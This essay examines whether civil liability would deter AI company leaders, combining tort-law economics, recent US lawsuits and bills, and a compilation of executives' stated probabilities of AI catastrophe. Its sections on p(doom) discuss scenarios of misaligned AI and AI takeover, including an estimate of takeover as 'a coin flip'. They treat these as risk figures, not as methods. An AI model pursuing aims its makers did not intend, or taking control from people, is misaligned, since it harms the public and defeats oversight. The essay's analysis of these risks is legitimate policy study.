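# AI company leaders' stated odds of catastrophe, and whether more liability would slow them

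## How liability is meant to deter, and why the leaders' warnings pose a puzzle

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, with stated odds of up to about one in four, yet they continue to build it. American lawmakers want to make these companies more careful by exposing them to lawsuits. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) liable in civil and criminal law for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Within a week, Representative Lori Trahan had drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It is not obvious why the prospect of paying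 damages would stop leaders who have gone ahead despite seeing a fair chance of a disaster that would harm them too.

### Tort law and the price of harm

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. In the United States, judges have made most of it case by case, and each state has its own version, which its legislature can change. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a sum meant to return victims, as far as money can, to the position they were in before the injury.

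The default rule is negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, even without a contract between them. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury, and usually loses if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. Courts judge what was reasonable by looking to precedent, expert opinion and industry practice, so a company that skipped a precaution all its competitors take will find it hard to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care.

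Under strict liability, a defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts reserve this mostly for activities they class as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the standard examples of someone who blasts with dynamite and must pay for damage from flying rubble, and someone who keeps a tiger and must pay if it bites a person.

These rules are meant to deter harm as well as compensate people for it. Suppose a tree surgeon fells trees beside other people's houses. If he works without ropes, each job has a one-in-ten chance of sending the tree through a neighbour's roof, which costs $20,000 to repair. Each job therefore does an average of $2,000 of damage to people who had no say in it, a cost economists call an externality. Ropes would add $500 to the job and cut the chance to one in fifty, which lowers the average damage to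 $400. The ropes are worth the money, but if the neighbours cannot sue, the tree surgeon pays for them and the neighbours get the benefit.

If he has to pay for the damaged roofs, using ropes reduces his expected liability (the probability of having to pay damages multiplied by the amount) from $2,000 to $400, so he buys them out of self-interest. He won't spend a further $1,000 on a crane that only halves the remaining risk, because it would save him just $200. Hiring the crane would also be wasteful by the theory's standard, since liability is meant to produce the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents, and that level usually leaves some risk.

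Under a negligence rule he also uses the ropes, because with them he has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. The two rules differ in how many trees he fells. Suppose a job brings in $700 before the cost of the ropes. Under strict liability he would spend $500 on ropes and expect to pay $400 in damages, so he turns the job down. Under negligence he spends the $500, keeps $200 and takes the job, leaving the neighbours with an average uncompensated loss of $400. In the terms of the economic literature, the two rules lead to the same level of care but different levels of activity.

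The decision to train a larger and more capable AI model looks like a choice about activity, and Weil argues that negligence mostly misses such choices. If he runs someone over in his SUV, he writes, the court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the risk. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks negligence law covers more of these choices than Weil allows. He points to a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and to a remark by the British judge Lord Reid, in a 1951 case, that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they cannot play it without substantial risk. He thinks a jury would be more likely to punish than to excuse a developer that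 released a model it could not make safe. These precedents fit the release of a model fairly well, but it is unclear how far courts would apply them to the earlier decision to train one.

The arithmetic also holds only if victims sue and win. If only one neighbour in four did so, ropes would save the tree surgeon $400 in expected liability, and he would stop buying them. AI developers could escape liability for much of the harm their systems cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Liability can also deter too much. Developers do not capture all the benefits their models bring to other people, so a company that had to pay for every harm could hold back a model that was worth releasing. This is largely why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability.

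Deterrence also depends on a company's own estimate of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the developers quickest to release will be those that judge their models safest, "however irrationally". By the same reasoning, a leader who thinks disaster quite likely should be unusually easy to deter, because a higher probability of disaster means a higher expected liability. This makes it even more puzzling that the most worried leaders keep developing AI.

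### When the harm is larger than the company

Expected liability tracks expected harm only as long as the defendant can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he cannot pay what a court awards. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly as he would treat one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. The victim bears the remaining $70,000, which does not affect how careful the defendant is.

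Suppose a company that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *p(x)*, and the accident causes a loss *L*. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p(x)L*. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected loss. A company under strict liability whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* will minimise *x* + *p(x)A* instead. It spends less on care because reducing the probability of an accident saves it only a fraction *A/L* of the expected loss prevented.

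Ramakrishnan illustrates the effect with an AI developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $200 billion disaster. Without a safety programme, the chance of disaster is 2%. The company can choose among three programmes at different prices. The table shows what follows under strict liability if the company has no insurance and cares only about its expected costs.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Expected liability with $5bn in assets | Company's total cost |
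|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m | $205m |

A company able to pay the full $200 billion would choose the comprehensive programme, which lowers the combined cost of precaution and expected harm to $400 million. The company with $5 billion chooses the basic one. It saves $190 million on safety and leaves other people facing an expected loss of $2 billion, ten times the expected loss under the comprehensive programme.

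Shavell found that negligence softens the problem because a defendant who takes due care escapes liability altogether, rather than just making it less likely. Ramakrishnan applies this to his example and concludes that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the costlier programmes. His figures support this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. If courts treated the advanced programme as the standard of reasonable care, the company would spend $50 million to avoid liability rather than face a total cost of $60 million. But a company with $5 billion to lose and a 2% chance of losing it stands to lose $100 million on average, so no rule about damages can make it worth spending $200 million on the comprehensive programme. On these figures, that programme becomes the cheapest option once the company has about $30 billion under negligence,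 or about $37.5 billion under strict liability. Both amounts are far below the $200 billion at stake, so a company can have reason to take the best precautions available even if it couldn't pay for the whole disaster.

The same shortfall also distorts the decision whether to go ahead at all. In Shavell's illustration, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million. The developer in the table would release its model for any gain above $60 million, even though, with the basic programme in place, the release would cost everyone, including the company, about $2 billion on average. A negligence rule does not fix this, because a company that has met the standard of care pays nothing for the remaining risk.

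Real frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have much more than $5 billion to lose. The problem therefore begins at a larger size of disaster for them, but some of the disasters under discussion are larger still, including human extinction, after which no one could sue. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage under one release and $5 trillion under the other, which is more profitable. Strict liability gives the company no reason to prefer the safer release. Weil makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so further deaths would cost the company nothing.

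Damages therefore press hardest on harms that a company could actually pay for, and the leaders' gravest warnings concern harms far outside that range.

### What US developers face now

On Ramakrishnan's reading of the law, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today. It covers bodily injury and property damage well enough, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm inconsistently. For example, if a developer's carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no one to sue under existing doctrine. Courts have also been reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, so strict liability on that ground is more a possibility than a present threat.

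Another route is products liability, whose rules for defective goods are partly strict and partly close to negligence. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether a model counts as a product or a service, and no state court has clearly settled that for software. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product and let claims against the company behind it, Character Technologies, go forward. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* called the ruling a "complete game-changer". By January 2026, the parties had agreed to settle. California has passed a law that stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

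Most of the early suits over physical and psychological harm concern individual users and their families. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch a day ahead of Google. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three new suits against the company in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Hacking may also lead to claims. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

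Proposals for new law vary widely. Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and Keith Porcaro argues for a similar approach in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal products liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Its sponsors justify the bill as a deterrent, and the committee's one-page summary presents it as a way to make companies put safety ahead of speed to market. Another Senate draft, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, would open developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims while overriding state AI rules. The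 model furthest from strict, unlimited liability is that of civilian nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes plant operators liable for radioactive releases but caps the amount.

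## What the leaders have said and what their numbers measure

People who work on AI usually call their odds of catastrophe a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, though nobody has settled what counts as doom. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum where people were debating the dangers of advanced AI. It spread in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. It returned to the headlines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

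Many of the leaders first went on record together in 2023, when they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), and two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand could have signed it sincerely.

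### The record

The one-in-four figure comes from Amodei. When a podcast host asked for his number in October 2023, he gave a 10 to 25% chance "that something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* includes his full answer, which combined several dangers: a model going wrong by itself, people or states misusing it, AI setting off conflict between them, and society failing to cope in some other way. In September 2025 he told an audience in Washington that he hated the term p(doom), then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. These add up to 100%, leaving no chance of a mixed outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely.

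Neither answer was a 25% chance of extinction, though journalists often treat them that way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* took Amodei's range and a similar one from Musk to mean that AI's makers see a 1 in 10, or maybe 1 in 5, chance that AI "wipes away our species".

Musk's view is harder to pin down because much of the reporting is second-hand. Most outlets give his range as 10 to 20%, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives 10 to 30%. According to DoNews' *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026), an interviewer from *The Economist* asked him in July 2026 whether he still saw a 10 to 20% risk of killer robots ending civilisation, and he did not deny the danger. The article's headline gives 20%, the top of the interviewer's range. In TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz says Musk gave him the same range for AI destroying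 humanity. Musk sounded milder when he spoke to China's state broadcaster on 23 September. In the Chinese transcript from 央视财经 (2026), he gives 90% to a prosperous future and 10% to the risk of being "replaced", which could mean extinction, machines taking charge, or something closer to mass unemployment.

Altman's stated view has changed more than any other leader's. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 his worst case was still "lights out for all of us", but by the end of that year he was saying that he did not expect extinction. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 he told a reporter the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low" and refused to give even a range. He then told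 Shontell, in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026), that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, which is a statement about values and gives no odds. In October he told *Vanity Fair* that the chance of AI ending civilisation was "non-zero", according to a Chinese account of the interview by 赵, *Altman深度访谈*. He added that it would also be catastrophic if a few companies or countries used AI to concentrate power.

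In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a chance of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, stops people from living normally. He explained that they might be dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*).

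Google's leaders avoid giving numbers. In a podcast interview in February 2024, Hassabis said only that the odds were "above zero", though he thought the question worth careful research. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer and another signatory of the 2023 statement, said that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

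Other leaders have dismissed the risk. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical" and compared people who feared it to someone in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes. By April 2024 he had narrowed his claim to the next year, saying that nothing Meta or its rivals would be working on came close to an existential risk. TechRadar reported that month that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put his p(doom) below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. He has since left to found AMI Labs and now calls any estimate a wild guess, though he still thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. *The New Yorker* reported in March 2024 that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's figure was zero. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI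 chips, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

Meta's public position may be shifting. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported in mid-2026 that Meta's current AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had joined Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in signing an open letter about AI-designed bioweapons. For leaders who go ahead because they think developing AI is safe, whether having to pay damages would make them more careful is the ordinary question of deterrence.

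| Date | Speaker | Odds | Outcome named | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2015 | Altman | No figure | End of humanity | None | Obsolete |
| 2016 | Zuckerberg | Fear "more hysterical" than valid | AI takeover | None | Obsolete |
| 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Ibrahim and others | No figure | Extinction | None | Center for AI Safety |
| Oct 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse and conflict | None | Obsolete |
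| Feb 2024 | Hassabis | Above zero | "Doom", undefined | None | Podcast interview |
| Mar 2024 | Andreessen | 0% | "Doom", undefined | None | *The New Yorker* |
| Apr 2024 | LeCun, then at Meta | Under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity | None | TechRadar |
| Apr 2024 | Zuckerberg | Not "in the ballpark" | Existential risks | Next year's work | Obsolete |
| Jun 2025 | Pichai | Underlying risk "pretty high" | "Doom", undefined | None | Axios |
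| Sep 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None | Axios |
| Jul 2026 | Musk | Did not dispute 10–20% | Killer robots ending civilisation | None | DoNews |
| Jul 2026 | Altman | "Very low" | AI wiping out humanity | None | TMZ |
| Aug 2026 | Ibrahim | "Not zero" | Extinction | None | Royle |
| Sep 2026 | Musk | 10% | Being "replaced" | None | 央视财经 |
| Oct 2026 | Altman | "Non-zero" | End of civilisation | None | 赵 |
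| Nov 2026 | Christiano | About 20% | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | Wilkins |

### What a figure can mean

A person's number can more than double depending only on which outcome it measures. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period at 46%. Either could be called his p(doom). Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, included even less severe outcomes when he defined an existential risk as one in which very many people are "harmed or killed". The difference matters for liability because lawsuits are possible only after disasters that leave survivors.

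Time limits vary just as much. Hubinger's was a decade and Hinton's has been three decades, while Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period". If the danger were the same every year, a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would mean about a 3% chance in the next ten years. These limits are also easy to misreport. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030.

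Some figures apply only if someone builds a certain kind of AI. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Bengio's 20%, from July 2023, instead accounts for the uncertainty about whether such AI would arrive. He estimated a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives at least 25%, so he must have allowed for something else that lowered the result. If human-level AI does arrive within the decade, his 20% becomes about 40%, which is more relevant to a leader who expects to build such a system soon.

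A forecast can also include or leave out what people will do about the danger. Pichai, for example, called the underlying risk high but was optimistic because he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows. Besides the 20%, Christiano's lecture included an estimate for the case where developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He thinks an AI takeover would then be "something like a coin flip", and he added that the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

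It is unclear how firmly anyone holds these numbers. Hinton has said that his own impression of the risk is above 50%, but he lowers it to 10 to 20% to account for what other people think. He also told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, accepted a range of 10 to 90% in 2023, which is close to saying that he did not know. Amodei's "somewhere between" 10 and 25% sounds more considered, but he has not published a calculation behind it comparable to Bengio's. There is still reason for caution despite this uncertainty, since someone who thinks 5% and 50% equally plausible should act as if the chance were 27.5%. But someone who holds an estimate this loosely can easily revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

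### A survey with a defined outcome

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these ambiguities by specifying the outcome and the date in advance. The team, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, questioned 272 AI experts in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025. After each round the experts saw one another's answers and reasons, and could change their own. The survey listed 24 risks, and for each one they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

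A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. It had to happen within five years. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the listed risks already do more damage than that each year.

The experts answered once assuming no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 for some of the risks they rated most dangerous.

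| Risk | No additional measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without additional measures, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. Even with them, none fell below 5%.

The highest of these figures is close to Amodei's 25%, but it describes a much smaller event, since a $100 billion loss would count even if nobody died. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of around 800 million deaths produced chances of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports a similar result from AI forecasting systems, which put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The difference in definition explains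 much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may have been more likely to volunteer.

The 24 figures also cannot be added together, because the same event could fall under several headings. The researchers did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless reported the top results as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and did not mention that financial losses could also meet the threshold.

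Despite these limits, the survey has two things that the leaders' statements lack. Its definition includes disasters costing around $100 billion, which the largest developers could conceivably pay. It also compares the risks with and without precautions, and the experts thought affordable, "pragmatic" measures would cut the worst risks by almost half. That estimate is rough because the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, and the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

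### Objections to a single number

Shendruk thinks p(doom) is a guess expressed as a percentage. Rain forecasts draw on physics and a long record of past weather, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights, but there is no record of AI-caused extinctions to draw on. She quotes the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their guesses better than anyone else's. In a forecasting exercise in late 2022, estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from zero to about 75% in nearly every group, and the highest group median was 4.75%. She argues that averaging such baseless estimates only produces another baseless estimate.

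Harford raises the related problem that nobody can score a forecast of extinction that comes true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them name a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting to see who was right. His newer project, the source of the AI forecasts above, partly avoids the problem by also covering smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths, which people can observe and which may provide evidence about larger ones.

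These critics are right that nobody has measured the risk. But deterrence depends on a company's own estimate of the risk, so even a baseless estimate can make the company cautious if it is 20%, or reckless if it is zero.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, whether they hold back a dangerous one, and how societies govern the technology. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. This seems slightly at odds with the 25% he gave in 2025, but the two are consistent if that figure was an average over choices that people had yet to make.

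Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are far more pessimistic than Amodei and want the field shut down, but make much the same complaint. They call a single probability "defeatist" because it does not distinguish people who think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. If most people with a high p(doom) think a catastrophe is preventable, but everyone assumes they think it isn't, their warnings could discourage the effort that would have prevented it.

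Suppose two leaders both put the chance of catastrophe at 22.5%. One thinks it is 40% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and that governments are equally likely to do either. The other thinks it is 22.5% whatever governments do. Only the first has any reason to support regulation as a way to reduce the risk.

The tree surgeon could judge whether ropes were worth their price only because he knew the odds with and without them. A company deciding on precautions needs the same comparison.

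### From the whole industry to one company

Even a well-defined p(doom) covers the risk from every company's models over many years. A developer pays only for harm that a court traces to its own conduct, so its expected liability depends on the chance that its own model causes the harm.

Five developers that each release four models a year for ten years would make 200 releases. If every release has the same independent chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, the probability that all 200 are safe is (1 − *q*)^200. If the chance of at least one catastrophe is 20%, that probability is 80%, and *q* is about 0.11%, or one in 900. Each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe over the decade is then about 4.4%. A leader who applied the 20% to the company's next release would overstate its risk by a factor of about 180.

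The risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly, because the most capable models are presumably the most dangerous. Suppose 190 of the releases are harmless and the other ten share the danger equally. Each of those ten then has a 2.2% chance of causing the catastrophe. The risks may also be linked. For example, all five companies might rely on the same training method, with a 20% chance that it fails disastrously in the first model to pass some level of ability. If the later models are safe whenever that one is, its release accounts for the entire 20%.

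The next table converts these chances into dollar amounts for a developer with payable damages of $500 billion, the most that it and its insurers could pay. The table assumes the catastrophe does at least that much damage.

| Where the 20% falls | Chance for one risky release | Expected liability for that release |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all 200 releases | 0.11% | about $560 million |
| Evenly on the ten most capable | 2.2% | about $11 billion |
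| On the first model past a threshold | 20% | $100 billion |

Expected liability can therefore differ by a factor of 180 for the same p(doom). The most accurate row depends on how AI systems fail, which the leaders' public figures don't measure. A company that thought its next model might be the first past the threshold would expect far more liability than one that thought the danger was spread thinly.

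All three amounts are also too high, because they are right only if victims survive, identify the model responsible, win in court and collect. Amodei's range includes war between states and a general failure of society to cope, and in those cases there may be no obvious company to sue.

The 20% doesn't measure how much the risk would fall if one company stopped, since its rivals might build the same models anyway. P(doom) also leaves out every harm short of catastrophe, such as an ordinary hacking incident. These harms are much more likely, and they may account for most of the damages a developer can expect to pay.

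## Whether the warnings are sincere

If the leaders don't believe the odds they give in interviews, those odds are a poor guide to how liability would affect them.

People read the leaders' warnings in four main ways. More than one reading can be right, because leaders may have different motives and a leader's motives can change.

The simplest reading is that the leaders mean their warnings. If so, their private statements should largely match their public ones, they should have given the warnings before they could gain from them, and they should sometimes give up money or speed because of them.

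The warnings may instead be advertising, since saying that a technology could end human existence implies that it is powerful. An opinion piece in Undark said that "doomsaying is great marketing". If the warnings are advertising, we would expect leaders to warn most when they are raising money, go quiet if the warnings start to drive customers away, and sound much calmer among themselves.

A third possibility is that the leaders want rules that would burden their rivals, a form of regulatory capture. Suppose a government required a safety licence that cost $100 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $200 million would spend half. The large developer's leader could therefore benefit from public fear without sharing it. Evidence for this explanation would be a leader supporting rules that mostly burden others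 while resisting rules that burden his own company.

Finally, the belief may be sincere but too abstract to guide action, like that of a smoker who accepts the figures on lung cancer and keeps smoking. Such leaders would express the same fear in private and even under oath, but they would set deadlines and budgets as if they weren't afraid.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and can't be held to it. Giving a p(doom) on a podcast is mostly cheap talk. Such a statement can be true, but a listener who knows that the speaker gains from being believed learns little from it, because someone who didn't mean it would say the same thing.

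A costly signal is a statement or act that would leave someone who did not mean it worse off. For example, if a man who lives below a dam sells his house at a loss to get away from it, that is better evidence that he believes the dam might burst than his saying so, because someone who thought the dam was sound would have kept the house.

Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and then sees him do something. The observer should update by this rule:

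odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × P(act | sincere) / P(act | insincere)

If all leaders, sincere or not, would give a warning, the likelihood ratio is 1 and an observer learns nothing from it. If 30% of sincere leaders but only 3% of insincere ones would make a particular sacrifice, the ratio is 10, and seeing a leader make it raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 91%. The absence of a sacrifice is much weaker evidence. On the same invented figures, 70% of sincere leaders and 97% of insincere ones would not make it, so the probability falls only to 42%. Keeping their jobs would be strong evidence against the leaders' sincerity only if nearly all sincere leaders would quit.

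### Before there was a product

Altman warned about superhuman AI in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. That June, according to Obsolete, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Musk had been warning for longer. Obsolete quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* on a dinner in 2014 at which Zuckerberg and several Facebook researchers tried to talk him out of it. Musk insisted that he genuinely thought AI was dangerous, and Metz writes that no one could tell whether he meant it or was posturing. Zuckerberg wanted the warnings to stop because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm by moving into AI, so at least one head of a large technology company thought such talk was bad for business.

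Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman made many of the founders' private emails public. In one from 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the researchers get start-up-style pay if the project worked. He added that they would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". A month later, in an email quoted by PC Gamer, he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

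These emails match what Altman was saying in public that year, which counts against the idea that he was calmer in private. However, he was writing to a very rich man who was known to fear AI and later gave OpenAI at least $38 million (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Someone who only wanted the money might have written much the same.

An email from 20 September 2017 is better evidence because sending it put OpenAI's funding at risk. OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman were negotiating a new structure with Musk and Altman. They objected that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They wrote that OpenAI existed to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They also told Altman that they could not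 fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Sutskever and Brockman were warning about one person controlling AI rather than about extinction.

The same email is also the best evidence that a sincere belief can fail to guide action. Sutskever and Brockman thought they might be having the highest-stakes conversation the world had ever seen, yet they admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said they hadn't pushed on the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough. They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they "don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

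### What witnesses said under oath

The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. The threat of a perjury charge discourages lying under oath, but it is hard to prove that a man lied about his own fears. Musk also had a reason to stress them, because he ran a for-profit rival to OpenAI and was seeking more than $150 billion on the ground that it had betrayed its founding mission, though OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that his real motive was "sour grapes".

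The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not settle what anyone believed. PC Gamer's writer, who read every document in the case, describes Musk as someone who contradicts himself from one day to the next, but thought he seemed sincere about the mission at the time.

According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, Altman was willing to mislead a colleague to avoid a precaution. He may not believe in the danger, or may believe in it only in the abstract, but he may also fear later models and have thought this one harmless.

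### How the message changed as the money grew

The companies with the most AI to sell mostly don't spread fear about it, though they would have reason to if fear sold AI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018 and was still very optimistic in 2023. Zuckerberg and Huang have been just as dismissive.

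This is good evidence against the claim that the whole industry promotes fear of an AI catastrophe, but Microsoft and Amazon had large, profitable businesses before the AI boom. Young companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which need tens of billions of dollars from investors, have more to gain from the idea that AI will change everything and could threaten human survival.

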